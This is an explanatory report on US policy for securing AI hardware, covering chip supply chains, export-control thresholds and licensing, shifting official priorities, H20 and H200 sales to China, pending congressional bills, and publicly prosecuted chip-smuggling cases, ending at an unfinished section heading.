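# Policymakers' priorities for securing AI hardware

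## What is AI hardware, and what does securing it mean?

AI hardware is the equipment used to train and run AI models. The central component is the AI chip, or accelerator, a processor that performs huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. AI hardware also includes memory, circuit boards, servers, network equipment, cooling and power supplies, and the data centres that house all of it. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, including the H100 and the newer Blackwell series, and its contractors make most of them in Asia.

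Governments treat this equipment as a national security matter because advanced civilian and military AI requires a great deal of it. Since October 2022, the United States has required a licence to export the most powerful AI chips to China. Officials now use "hardware security" for four aims: keeping chips away from rivals, making sure the chips they use themselves are free of tampering, guarding the data centres where chips are installed, and keeping supplies flowing. These aims call for different measures, and a measure that serves one can undermine another.

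### From design file to data centre

Nvidia's B300, a Blackwell chip on sale in 2026, shows how many companies handle a chip. Nvidia owns no chip factories, and its *2026 Annual Report* (2026) names outside suppliers for every stage of manufacture. The table shows a typical route, with common examples of the firms that sell and install the finished servers.

| Stage | What happens | Typical companies | Who gets it next |
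|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Engineers lay out the circuits in a design file | Nvidia (United States) | The foundry, as a file |
| Foundry | A contract factory prints the circuits onto silicon wafers | TSMC (Taiwan), Samsung (South Korea) | The packaging plant |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack chips that feed data to the processor at high speed | SK Hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (United States) | The packaging plant |
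| Packaging | A process called CoWoS joins processor and memory on one base | TSMC (Taiwan) | The assembler |
| Assembly and testing | Contractors mount the chips on boards, often eight to a board | Hon Hai, Wistron (Taiwan), Fabrinet (Thailand) | The server maker |
| Server building | The server maker adds ordinary processors, networking, power and cooling | Dell, Supermicro (United States) | A distributor, or the final buyer |
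| Distribution and resale | Traders buy in bulk and sell on | TD Synnex, Ingram Micro (United States), many regional firms | The final buyer |
| Data centre | The operator installs the servers | Microsoft, Amazon, Google (United States) | Nobody, though customers may rent the chip over a network |

Nvidia picks its own manufacturing contractors, so it knows who holds the chip through the first half of this route. It knows less about the second half, because its direct customers are mostly board makers, server makers and distributors, which often aren't the firms that will use the chip. For the fiscal year that ended in January 2026, Nvidia estimates that 76% of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end customers in the United States and Europe, which leaves about a quarter from end customers elsewhere.

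This makes a sales ban hard to enforce. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), told Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that every sale between the designer and the end user creates an opening for smugglers, and that American investigators have trouble detecting a diverted chip or intervening because the factories are abroad. In CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), Feldgoise and two colleagues therefore recommend making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip is meant to be, however often it changes hands. That body could be the export control agency, the chip designer or a trusted third party.

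### Four aims under one name

Export controls aim to deny chips to rivals, and this aim has produced most of the rules described below. The concern is that a chip with nothing wrong with it will end up in a rival's hands.

Trusting one's own chips is nearly the reverse problem, because a chip can arrive where it should and still be counterfeit or have been altered on the way. The same chain of custody matters here, but it has to start with the design file, which an intruder could change before any chip exists. Manufacturers with especially sensitive orders used to send employees to watch the production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. That is expensive, and hard to do for millions of chips.

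Protecting installed chips means using guards, locks and cyber defences to prevent theft, sabotage and network intrusion once the servers are running. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs US export controls, made such protection a condition of a trade programme in 2024. *Export License Exception Expanded*, a note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, describes how BIS let data centres in certain countries qualify in advance for chip shipments if they met strict standards of physical and cyber security.

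The remaining aim is to protect the supply of chips and the materials for them. According to *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. A crisis around Taiwan would therefore affect nearly every buyer at once.

Officials sometimes combine these aims in one policy. In January 2026 BIS eased its policy on selling some older AI chips to China, and *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets conditions that serve several of the aims. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American customer's order or take factory capacity away from chips for American users. Shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to US customers. The Chinese buyer must have physical security at its site and screen remote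 users of the chips. An independent laboratory in the United States must test samples from each shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the exporter declared.

Location tracking is the clearest case of the aims conflicting. Some members of Congress want exported AI chips to confirm their location and have proposed the Chip Security Act, which was still a bill at the end of October 2026. Tracking would help American investigators find chips that end up in the wrong country, but it would also mean that foreign buyers own hardware that reports on them. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip it had designed for the Chinese market. Chinese regulators cited claims by US experts that the chip could reveal its location or be shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that the H20 contained any backdoor.

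CSIS likens the dispute to the one over the Clipper chip, a 1990s encryption device whose keys the US government could obtain. The chip drove some customers to European and Asian products. Supporters of the bill reject the comparison. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that under the bill, companies would hold the location data and alert the authorities only on credible evidence of diversion or tampering, and no agency would get a live feed.

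That reply addresses direct government surveillance, but it is less reassuring to a buyer who has to trust an American company that is legally required to report on that buyer. However, the H20 affair is poor evidence that the chip was unsafe, because Beijing had its own reasons to complain. Nvidia reports that the Chinese government has encouraged customers to buy from Chinese competitors. It is mostly guesswork so far whether buyers in countries friendlier to the US would switch suppliers because of tracking. CSIS relies on an analogy with Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which reconsidered buying the F-35 fighter jet partly because of US control through its software.

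Denial can also hinder supply. Nvidia is trying to reduce its dependence on Asia, but it warns investors that export controls could limit where it can set up alternative manufacturing.

### The control list and its yardstick

BIS keeps a list of items subject to US export controls, with a coded entry for each type, and powerful AI chips come under entry 3A090. In the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the upper tier of that entry covers any chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. It also covers data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. Without the density test, a buyer could get round the limit by combining many smaller chips that each fell just below it.

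BIS defines TPP as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the theoretical peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. One such operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (A × B + C). The industry counts that as two operations, hence the 2, and so the speed printed on a datasheet usually includes the doubling already. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Two instructions settle the doubtful cases. The exporter must use the "dense" speed, which gives no credit for skipping zeros, and if a chip can work at several bit lengths, the highest resulting TPP counts.

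For the B300, Nvidia publishes a dense speed of 108 petaflops at four bits for a board of eight chips. One chip therefore manages 13.5 petaflops, or 13,500 trillion operations per second, which corresponds to 6,750 MacTOPS:

TPP = 2 × 6,750 × 4 = 54,000.

The same board's speeds at eight and sixteen bits both come to 36,000 per chip, so the higher four-bit result counts. It is more than eleven times the 4,800 threshold. About 222 of these chips would reach the 12,000,000 TPP limit that BIS set in November 2026 for data centres serving certain foreign companies.

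TPP is easy to calculate from public figures, which helps in a rule that thousands of companies have to follow, but it is crude. The B300 looks 50% more powerful than its predecessor, the B200, which has a TPP of 36,000, although Nvidia lists identical speeds for the two at eight and sixteen bits. The formula also ignores how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or exchange it with other chips, and these speeds matter as much as arithmetic for many AI tasks. The US government ran into this problem with the H20. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence for China, along with any other chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth.

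Earlier measures also became outdated. *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (Federal Register, 2006) explains that BIS was dropping a measure called CTP because the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce had concluded that it could not keep up with changes in computer design. In particular, CTP did not distinguish ordinary commercial machines from specialised ones with more military value.

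### Licences, foreign-made chips and the exporter's duties

Putting an item on the list does not ban its export, but the exporter has to work out whether the destination, buyer and use require a licence and, if they do, apply to BIS before shipping.

The destinations that require a licence have changed repeatedly. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced AI chips have needed a licence since 19 November 2026 for three groups of countries, which BIS labels D:1, D:4 and D:5. China is in D:5, the group under a US arms embargo, and the other two include Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam. BIS also added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand because of the risk of diversion, but excluded qualifying customers headquartered in the United States.

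Whether a buyer needs a licence depends on its nationality as well as its address. BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), issued on 31 May, confirmed that a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, needs a licence wherever it is located. This includes, for example, a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Europe.

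BIS and other departments then review the application under a stated policy. Under a "presumption of denial", they reject it unless the applicant can show a strong reason for an exception, while "case-by-case" review has no presumed outcome. The January 2026 rule moved exports from the United States to China into case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second, such as Nvidia's H200. The B300, which has a TPP of 54,000, still faces a presumption of denial.

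A licence does not guarantee a sale, either. In February 2026 the US government gave Nvidia a licence to ship small amounts of the H200 to specific Chinese customers. The chips first had to enter the United States for inspection, which made them subject to a 25% import tariff. When Nvidia published its annual report, it had earned nothing under the licence and did not know whether China would let the chips in.

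Most of these chips never need to enter the United States, so the controls would achieve little if they covered only goods leaving the country. BIS extends them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers certain goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, summarises the controls as applying to advanced chips produced with US inputs and technology. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls* (2024) added more rules of this type, and in November 2026 BIS kept the worldwide scope of the rule for AI chips. For example, if TSMC makes a B300 in Taiwan, a contractor builds it into a server in Malaysia and a distributor sells the server to a firm in Vietnam, the distributor needs a US licence. The rules also cover later resales, both across borders ("reexports") and within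 one country ("in-country transfers").

Companies do much of the checking themselves. Several controls apply only when the seller has "knowledge" of a forbidden user or use, but US rules count awareness of a high probability as knowledge, so a seller can't avoid these controls by deliberately not asking. Sellers therefore have a duty of due diligence, which in practice means checking who owns the customer, whether the order size fits its business, and whether the delivery address is a working data centre. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from another Washington think tank, notes that AI chip companies typically lack defence companies' long experience with sensitive exports.

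After delivery, officials can carry out an end-use check, visiting the site or making inquiries to confirm that the goods are where the exporter declared and that the buyer is using them as declared. BIS also uses trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry and companies' own admissions. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the realistic goal is to break up large smuggling rings, since stopping every diverted chip is impossible. Even an inspector who finds every chip in place learns little about who is using it. As CSIS points out, a chip in Singapore might be used by an American university or a Chinese military contractor.

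### Who does what in the US government

- BIS writes the control list, handles licence applications, and investigates violations.
- The Justice Department prosecutes smugglers, and its indictments supply much of the public evidence about how smuggling works.
- The Pentagon helps to review controls and licences, alongside the State and Energy Departments, and has to be able to trust the chips in its own systems.
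- The intelligence agencies gather information on smuggling networks for BIS, a task that CNAS urged them in 2025 to make a top priority.
- Congress passes the laws behind the controls, chiefly the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and sets BIS's budget, which stood at $191 million in 2025 when the White House asked for $313 million for the following year.

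## Which risks have US officials put first since 2022?

For most of the time since October 2022, US officials' main concern has been that advanced American chips will strengthen China's armed forces. They have revised their view of how the chips would reach those forces several times. Since 2025 they have disagreed about whether selling chips to China increases or reduces the danger. Several of the main documents also mention tampering, data-centre protection and security of supply, usually as much lower priorities.

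| Document or event | Date | Danger that officials named first or stressed most |
|---|---|---|
| First BIS controls on AI chips | October 2022 | Chinese weapons, military planning and repression |
| Revised BIS controls | October 2023 | The same uses, reached through redesigned chips and third countries |
| Report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | November 2024 | China building human-level AI first |
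| AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | Adversaries obtaining powerful AI through third countries |
| House China committee's report on DeepSeek | April 2025 | Chinese access to Americans' data |
| Withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule | May 2025 | Harm to US companies and alliances |
| AI Action Plan | July 2025 | Losing the AI race |
| H200 rule | January 2026 | Losing US technological leadership |
| Annual threat testimony | March 2026 | On AI, China as the strongest competitor |
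| Senate Banking Committee hearing | December 2026 | Diversion of chips to China |

### From weapons to workarounds

BIS justified the October 2022 controls mainly by pointing to the Chinese military. It argued that advanced chips and supercomputers could help China develop weapons of mass destruction, plan military operations faster and run autonomous weapons. It also cited human rights abuses. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, had argued more broadly that the United States should no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in key technologies and needed as large a lead as possible.

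These two reasons lead to different rules. Blocking sales to military buyers might be enough if the worry is a missile programme, but if it is the size of the American lead, every large Chinese AI company is a problem, whatever it does with its chips. Officials have moved between the two reasons ever since, often within a single document. Sullivan described the policy as a "small yard" of restricted technologies behind a "high fence". Triolo argues in *Rethinking the Small Yard, High Fence* that the restrictions have since expanded to cover large parts of the semiconductor and computing industries.

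Some of that growth was a response to what companies did. In 2022 BIS controlled a chip only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections on its two best chips and sold the results in China as the A800 and H800. In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and adopted the TPP and performance density limits described above. It also extended licensing to dozens of countries besides China, and to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated, because it feared buyers would go through intermediaries.

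BIS had unusually good evidence for the first of these changes because the workaround was sold openly. But the new limits led to another workaround, Nvidia's H20, which has a TPP of roughly 2,370, just under the 2,400 at which the lower tier of the 2023 controls begins.

### The Diffusion Rule

By January 2025, BIS was trying to control where AI chips went worldwide. It published the AI Diffusion Rule five days before President Biden left office, and warned that adversaries could use powerful AI to develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The rule divided countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips more or less freely, and arms-embargoed countries such as China could buy almost none. All other countries faced a limit on imports.

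For most countries in the middle tier, BIS set the limit at a combined TPP of 790 million through 2027. An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit was equivalent to

790,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 50,000 H100s.

Small orders did not count towards the cap. Large cloud companies could also avoid it by qualifying for a special status, which required them to meet security standards, keep most of their computing power in the United States and allied countries, and put no more than 7% of it in any one middle-tier country. The rule also covered the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most powerful closed AI models. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

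The evidence for these limits was weaker than for the 2023 changes. Credible reports described smuggling through Southeast Asia, but the middle tier also included Switzerland, Portugal and Poland, which nobody had identified as major smuggling routes. The limits make more sense as a way to keep most of the world's AI computing under friendly control, a much broader goal than stopping diversion.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it. BIS now argued that the rule would have burdened American innovators and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-class partners. It also warned companies that day about diversion tactics and about using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world. The same day, President Trump was in Saudi Arabia, which the rule had placed in the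 middle tier, and Nvidia announced a large chip sale to a state-backed company there.

BIS returned to a small part of the idea in November 2026, when it extended licensing to more countries.

### Winning the race

While BIS worried about where chips went, other officials focused on who would build the best AI. In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like" programme its top recommendation. The programme's goal was for the United States to be first to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or beats people at nearly all mental tasks.

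In April 2025, the House China committee published a report on DeepSeek, a Chinese developer whose cheap and capable models had surprised American competitors. The committee first claimed that DeepSeek sends Americans' data to China, then turned to censorship and the copying of American models. It also claimed that DeepSeek used tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that the United States restricts.

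In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*. Deregulation comes before chips in the plan, but its hardware proposals cover all four aims set out earlier. The White House asked the Commerce Department to explore location verification for advanced chips and to work with the intelligence agencies on enforcement. It wanted controls on the components of chipmaking machines, because existing rules mostly covered complete machines. It also called for high-security data centres for military and intelligence work, AI infrastructure free of equipment from foreign adversaries, and more chip manufacturing in the United States.

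The White House also planned to promote exports by selling allies complete packages of American AI technology, including chips, so that they would not turn to rivals. That plan is compatible with denying chips to China. The two goals came into conflict because the administration had begun applying the same reasoning to China itself about a week earlier, when it let Nvidia resume sales of the H20.

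Intelligence officials have given less guidance on hardware than one might expect. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) compares three years of the annual threat assessment. In 2024 the agencies worried about new chemical weapons, fake content and surveillance. In 2025 they stressed China's strategy to become the most influential AI power by 2030. In 2026 they noted that armed forces had already used AI to choose targets and speed up decisions.

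Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, presented the 2026 assessment to senators in March and called China the "most capable competitor" in AI (Gabbard 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*). But she began with migration and drug trafficking, and said nothing about AI chips, smuggling or export controls. She discussed Taiwan as a military question, without mentioning its chip factories. The written assessment may have given hardware more weight. Kozlowskyj (2026), in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, reads it as treating advanced semiconductors as one of the main components of national power. The agencies' public statements support the premise that China is the main rival in AI, but do little to show that smuggling is a bigger risk than others such as sabotage or a blockade of Taiwan.

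Congress was much more specific in December 2026, when the Senate Banking Committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips smuggled into China and about Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting them. In his opening statement, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman, named "chip smuggling, third country intermediaries, and remote access workarounds" as the ways around the controls (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, was as worried about legal sales as about illegal ones. She accused Huang of putting profit before national security and asked why the government had let him.

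The hearings did not establish how many AI chips had been diverted. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, considers that number the most important thing for the hearings to find out, and reports that Huang could not or would not give it. Huang told senators that he probably became aware of possible smuggling around 2025.

### The H20 and the H200

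The argument about legal sales began with the H20. When the government imposed a licence requirement on the chip in April 2025, it told Nvidia that the chip might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. Nvidia took a charge of about $4.5 billion for H20 stock and orders that it could no longer use. The administration reversed the requirement in July, and in August Trump announced that Nvidia would give the government 15% of its revenue from the sales.

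A much bigger step followed on 8 December 2025. According to JD Supra, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China, and that its competitor AMD could sell the comparable MI325X, in exchange for a 25% fee. The H200 has a TPP of about 15,800 and can do nearly seven times as much arithmetic as the H20. The fee took the form of the import tariff mentioned earlier, possibly because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Critics question whether the tariff is legal.

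Some of BIS's other licence conditions show which risks worried it. Applicants must list any of the buyer's remote users who are located in, or have parent companies in, China, Russia, Iran or five other places. If a Chinese company wants the same chips for a data centre in Malaysia, the easier review does not apply, and BIS still presumes that it will refuse the licence. This makes more sense if BIS wanted every sale to go through the American testing and tariff process than if it was mainly concerned with location, since the chips would be easier to inspect in Malaysia than in China. BIS expected about 100 extra licence applications a year.

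Khawam (2026) calculates in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that China could buy nearly 900,000 H200-equivalent chips even with the cap at half of US sales. Measured by total processing performance, that is about eighteen times the basic limit the Diffusion Rule would have set for Portugal.

### The case for selling, and what China did

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, made the main argument for sales. He argued that Chinese companies that can't buy American chips will buy from Huawei and other Chinese makers, which will use the money to improve. Sales would instead lead Chinese companies to build their AI on American technology, so Washington would keep some leverage over them. American companies would also earn revenue that they could spend on research. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) repeated the point about technology in a press release, quoting its head, Jeffrey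 Kessler, as saying that controlled H200 sales "will strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

Little of the revenue has arrived. China told its companies not to buy the H20, citing security concerns. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials held emergency meetings and told the big technology companies to pause their orders. *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US* (Roy, 2026) noted in January 2026 that Sacks himself was describing China as "rejecting" the chip. China later gave some companies conditional approval. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Nvidia had stopped selling H200s under licence by December 2026, although it had earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China in the latest quarter.

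A long ban might cost American companies more than these figures suggest. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, studied a scenario in which much broader controls split the American and Chinese chip industries. That policy is far more drastic than refusing to sell a few top AI chips, so the study is a poor guide to the cost of an H200 ban.

Events have undermined the argument about dependence even more. Khawam reports that Beijing required companies to buy Chinese chips alongside the imported ones. Wei Shaojun, a leader of China's semiconductor industry association, told state media that the purpose of importing was "to catch up better". Sacks had explained his strategy in public, and Beijing evidently understood it and did not intend to go along with it.

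The remaining claim is that H200 sales slow down Huawei. That requires Chinese companies to buy H200s in place of Huawei chips, but they want more chips than Chinese factories can make. Khawam puts the 900,000 H200 equivalents at roughly twice what China's factories were expected to produce in 2026. In such a shortage, Huawei can sell everything it makes, and imports mostly add to the total supply. The claim looks like the weakest part of the case at the moment, though it could become stronger if Chinese production catches up with demand.

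### The case against selling

One of opponents' two main arguments is that the Chinese military will use the chips. Janet Egan and James Sanders of CNAS point out that chips can move once inside China, and that the most likely buyers have documented links to the military. The Pentagon lists Tencent, for example, as a "Chinese Military Company". McGuire, who wants to end all AI chip sales to China, argues that no permissive policy can both be enforceable and protect national security.

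A buyer's military links are a good reason not to rely on the licence conditions, because BIS has few ways to check what the buyer does inside China. The links show that a company could pass chips or computing time to the armed forces, but they are weaker evidence of how much the armed forces would benefit, and critics have said much less about what H200s in particular would add.

The other argument is that China is short of advanced chips. Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, told a House committee that this shortage is the "central bottleneck" holding back Chinese AI. Chinese scientists have supported this view. In January 2026 Alibaba's top AI scientist put the chance of a Chinese company leading the world in AI within five years at 20% at most, mainly because of the shortage of computing power. A company that wants more chips has a reason to complain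 about a shortage, but admitting to one is also embarrassing for a leading Chinese company.

Beijing turned down the H200 even though computing power is scarce. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a negotiating tactic, and AJ Kourabi of the research firm SemiAnalysis believes that China wants both self-sufficiency and the best available chips. Chinese companies and the Chinese government also want different things. The companies have asked for millions of chips, while the government has to consider its dependence on a supplier that banned one chip in April and allowed it again in July.

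On balance, China's behaviour fits the scarcity argument better than Sacks's. His strategy could work only if Beijing accepted dependence on the US in return for better chips, and Beijing has mostly declined. But so few H200s have been sold that the effects of large sales remain untested. Such sales might have made China more dependent, or they might have helped it train much better models.

### The AI Overwatch Act

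Members of Congress introduced the *AI OVERWATCH Act* in December 2025, the same month Trump opened the way to H200 sales. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 21 January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. It would have sorted chips into two groups, according to Khawam.

For chips such as the H200, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving a licence for China or another "country of concern". Congress could then block the sale by joint resolution. The bill's sponsors copied this procedure from the law on arms sales. Members have introduced about 300 such resolutions under that law, but none has blocked a sale, because the president can veto them. The procedure does bring sales into public view, and the threat of objections under the arms law often leads officials to negotiate before they notify Congress.

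The Commerce Department would have to refuse licences for more powerful chips, including the best Blackwells. The January version of the bill allowed no waiver and extended the refusal to some weaker chips first marketed after 1 January 2026, so that Nvidia could not design another H20 to fit just under the limit. The bill would also have cancelled existing licences and frozen new ones until the administration sent Congress a strategy for beating China in AI.

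By July the ban on Blackwell-class chips had a time limit, which negotiators had cut from two years to 18 months, according to an article republished by the Office of Senator Jim Banks (2026), the measure's Republican sponsor in the Senate. His office's *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) presents the ban as putting Trump's own restrictions into law. That is partly fair, since BIS already presumes that it will refuse licences for these chips, but the bill's main effect would be to stop the president from changing his mind, as he did over the H20. Sacks recognised this, replying "Correct" when someone on social media called the January version an attack on presidential authority.

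If the bill became law in December 2026, the ban would expire around June 2028, about seven months before Trump's term ends. Faisal reports that the negotiated version also keeps the 30-day review for other advanced chips and covers Chinese companies that use chips remotely in foreign data centres.

### The MATCH Act

Banning chip sales does little good in the long run if China can make enough of its own. The MATCH Act concerns lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Export controls have kept the best of these machines out of China, so Chinese factories use an older type that prints with deep ultraviolet light. Printing the same layer several times lets these factories make finer circuits than a single pass allows.

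*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that China has several hundred of these older machines and can almost certainly print millions of high-end chip dies in 2026. A die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits, and Huawei packages these dies into AI chips. In October 2025, the House China committee reported that Chinese companies had spent $38 billion in a year on equipment from five leading American, Dutch and Japanese suppliers, most of it legally.

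The forecast behind Khawam's comparison implies that China would make chips equivalent to about 450,000 H200s in 2026. That seems hard to reconcile with AEI's estimate, but both could be right, because a die is only part of a finished chip, Huawei's chips are weaker than Nvidia's, and a factory that can print a die may lack the memory to go with it. If AEI is right about the trend, controls on chips will matter less over time and controls on machines will matter more.

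The bill relies on other countries because the most important machines come from ASML in the Netherlands, and Tokyo Electron in Japan is another major supplier. The April 2026 committee text (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would tell US officials to start talks at once with allied governments, asking them to control exports of the key machines to all of China and all relevant exports to its most important chip factories. A similar amendment in June (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have given officials 90 days to identify the machines and factories, with yearly updates for five years.

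In the version negotiated by December, according to Faisal, allies would have 150 days to bring their controls into line. McGuire expects the measure to ban exports to China of all ASML's immersion machines, the most advanced ones that China can still buy. The negotiators softened an earlier version that would have banned ASML from maintaining restricted machines in China, and ASML would now need American permission to do so. This could matter a great deal, because China already has hundreds of machines that need maintenance to keep running.

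The costs would fall heavily on an ally, the Netherlands, whose chip-equipment maker ASML expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Beijing also objected in July, when the Senate's defence bill incorporated the MATCH Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Chip Security Act, which concerns the tracking of exported chips (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

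### Where the bills stand

The House passed its version of the annual defence bill on 22 July 2026 by 216 votes to 212, but the parties did not split over the chip measures. Lee (2026) reports in *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* that Democrats in both chambers opposed the bill because of the war in Iran, and that Senate Democrats had blocked their chamber's version the week before the House vote.

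On 3 December, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang, Scott gave the last approval needed to add the three chip measures to the defense bill. The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), is dated 8 December. Hindustan Times' *New defence bill pushed in US with fresh China chip restrictions* (2026) confirms that the bill includes language from all three measures. CFi.CN's *美国防法案拟禁英伟达Blackwell芯片出口18个月* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, adds that a vote was possible that week. As of 9 December 2026, the bill had not passed.

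Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the chip measures in the bill have a good chance of passing. But the final vote is a poor measure of support for them, because the bill passes routinely and also covers forests and water projects. The committee votes are a better measure. According to American Compass, a conservative think tank that supports the measures, those votes were 36 to 8 for the MATCH Act and 42 to 0 for the Chip Security Act.

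### Evidence, bargaining and scandal

The October 2023 revision was the clearest response to evidence, because Nvidia had plainly built the A800 and H800 to fit the existing rules. The MATCH Act also has a reasonable factual basis, since China has been buying the equipment, but forecasts of what China will make with it are uncertain.

Trade talks explain the H20 reversal much better than any technical finding does, since the chip did not change between April and July 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said publicly that the decision was part of a deal to get rare earth magnets from China, which American manufacturers badly needed. Bresnick (2026), in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, argues that fear of Chinese restrictions on rare earths pushed the administration into a wider technology truce. If so, officials accepted more risk from selling chips to China in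 order to reduce the risk of losing essential hardware materials.

The clearest example of industry pressure is the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chip companies serve American customers before Chinese ones. The Senate passed it in 2025, but according to The Star's *Trump signs defence bill restricting investment in Chinese tech, military firms* (2025), Congress left it out of that year's final defence bill after Nvidia protested and the White House reportedly came out against it. BIS then put a similar idea into its H200 conditions. In September 2026, Mills (2026) reported in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* that Nvidia and AMD were lobbying the White House to remove or weaken the new chip measures.

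This time the lobbying seems to have failed, probably partly because of the Megaspeed scandal. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the November 2026 export rule the first policy response to the scandal. But the scandal doesn't explain what is in the new measures. The House committee had approved the AI Overwatch Act ten months earlier, and FDD Action (2026), a group that lobbies for tougher controls, had organised a letter in June asking Congress for all three bills. By December, the measures had become harder to oppose. At the hearing, Banks reminded Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against Banks's earlier bill, and asked Huang why he was now in favour.

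## How do restricted chips reach barred buyers?

In the best-documented cases, smugglers bought AI chips through ordinary commercial channels and lied about the goods, the buyer or the destination. Smuggling grew quickly once Chinese companies needed it. In *DeepSeek*, testimony to a House committee, CSIS researcher Allen (2025) found no public evidence of large-scale smuggling before October 2023, while Chinese companies could still buy the A800 and H800 legally. Industry sources told Allen that smugglers were moving H100s on a large scale by early 2024. That year, journalists at The Information interviewed people in eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.

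### False paperwork

The simplest method is to ship the chips under a false description. In December 2025, the Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced the results of an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. Between October 2024 and May 2025, Texas businessman Alan Hao Hsu and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips. They falsified shipping papers to hide what the goods were and who would receive them. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025. Hsu faced up to ten years in prison at his sentencing, which was scheduled for 18 February 2026.

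Prosecutors also charged two other men, who were in custody in December 2025, when the allegations against them were still unproven. According to the complaint against Fanyue Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, his associates got Nvidia chips through straw purchasers, who claimed to be buying for customers in the United States or in countries that needed no licence. Workers in several American warehouses then allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels with the name of a fake company, "SANDKYAN". The export papers described the chips as generic computer parts. Benlin Yuan, the head of a Chinese IT company's American subsidiary, allegedly found people to inspect the relabelled chips and discussed what story to tell after officials detained a shipment.

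Investigators seized over $50 million in Nvidia hardware and cash, roughly a third of the value Hsu admitted to, so a large share of the hardware probably got through. The local US attorney called the chips "the building blocks of AI superiority". That same week, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China. The announcement makes it harder for the government to argue that every smuggled H200 is a grave threat, though it doesn't excuse Hsu, who had no licence.

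### Buying for someone else

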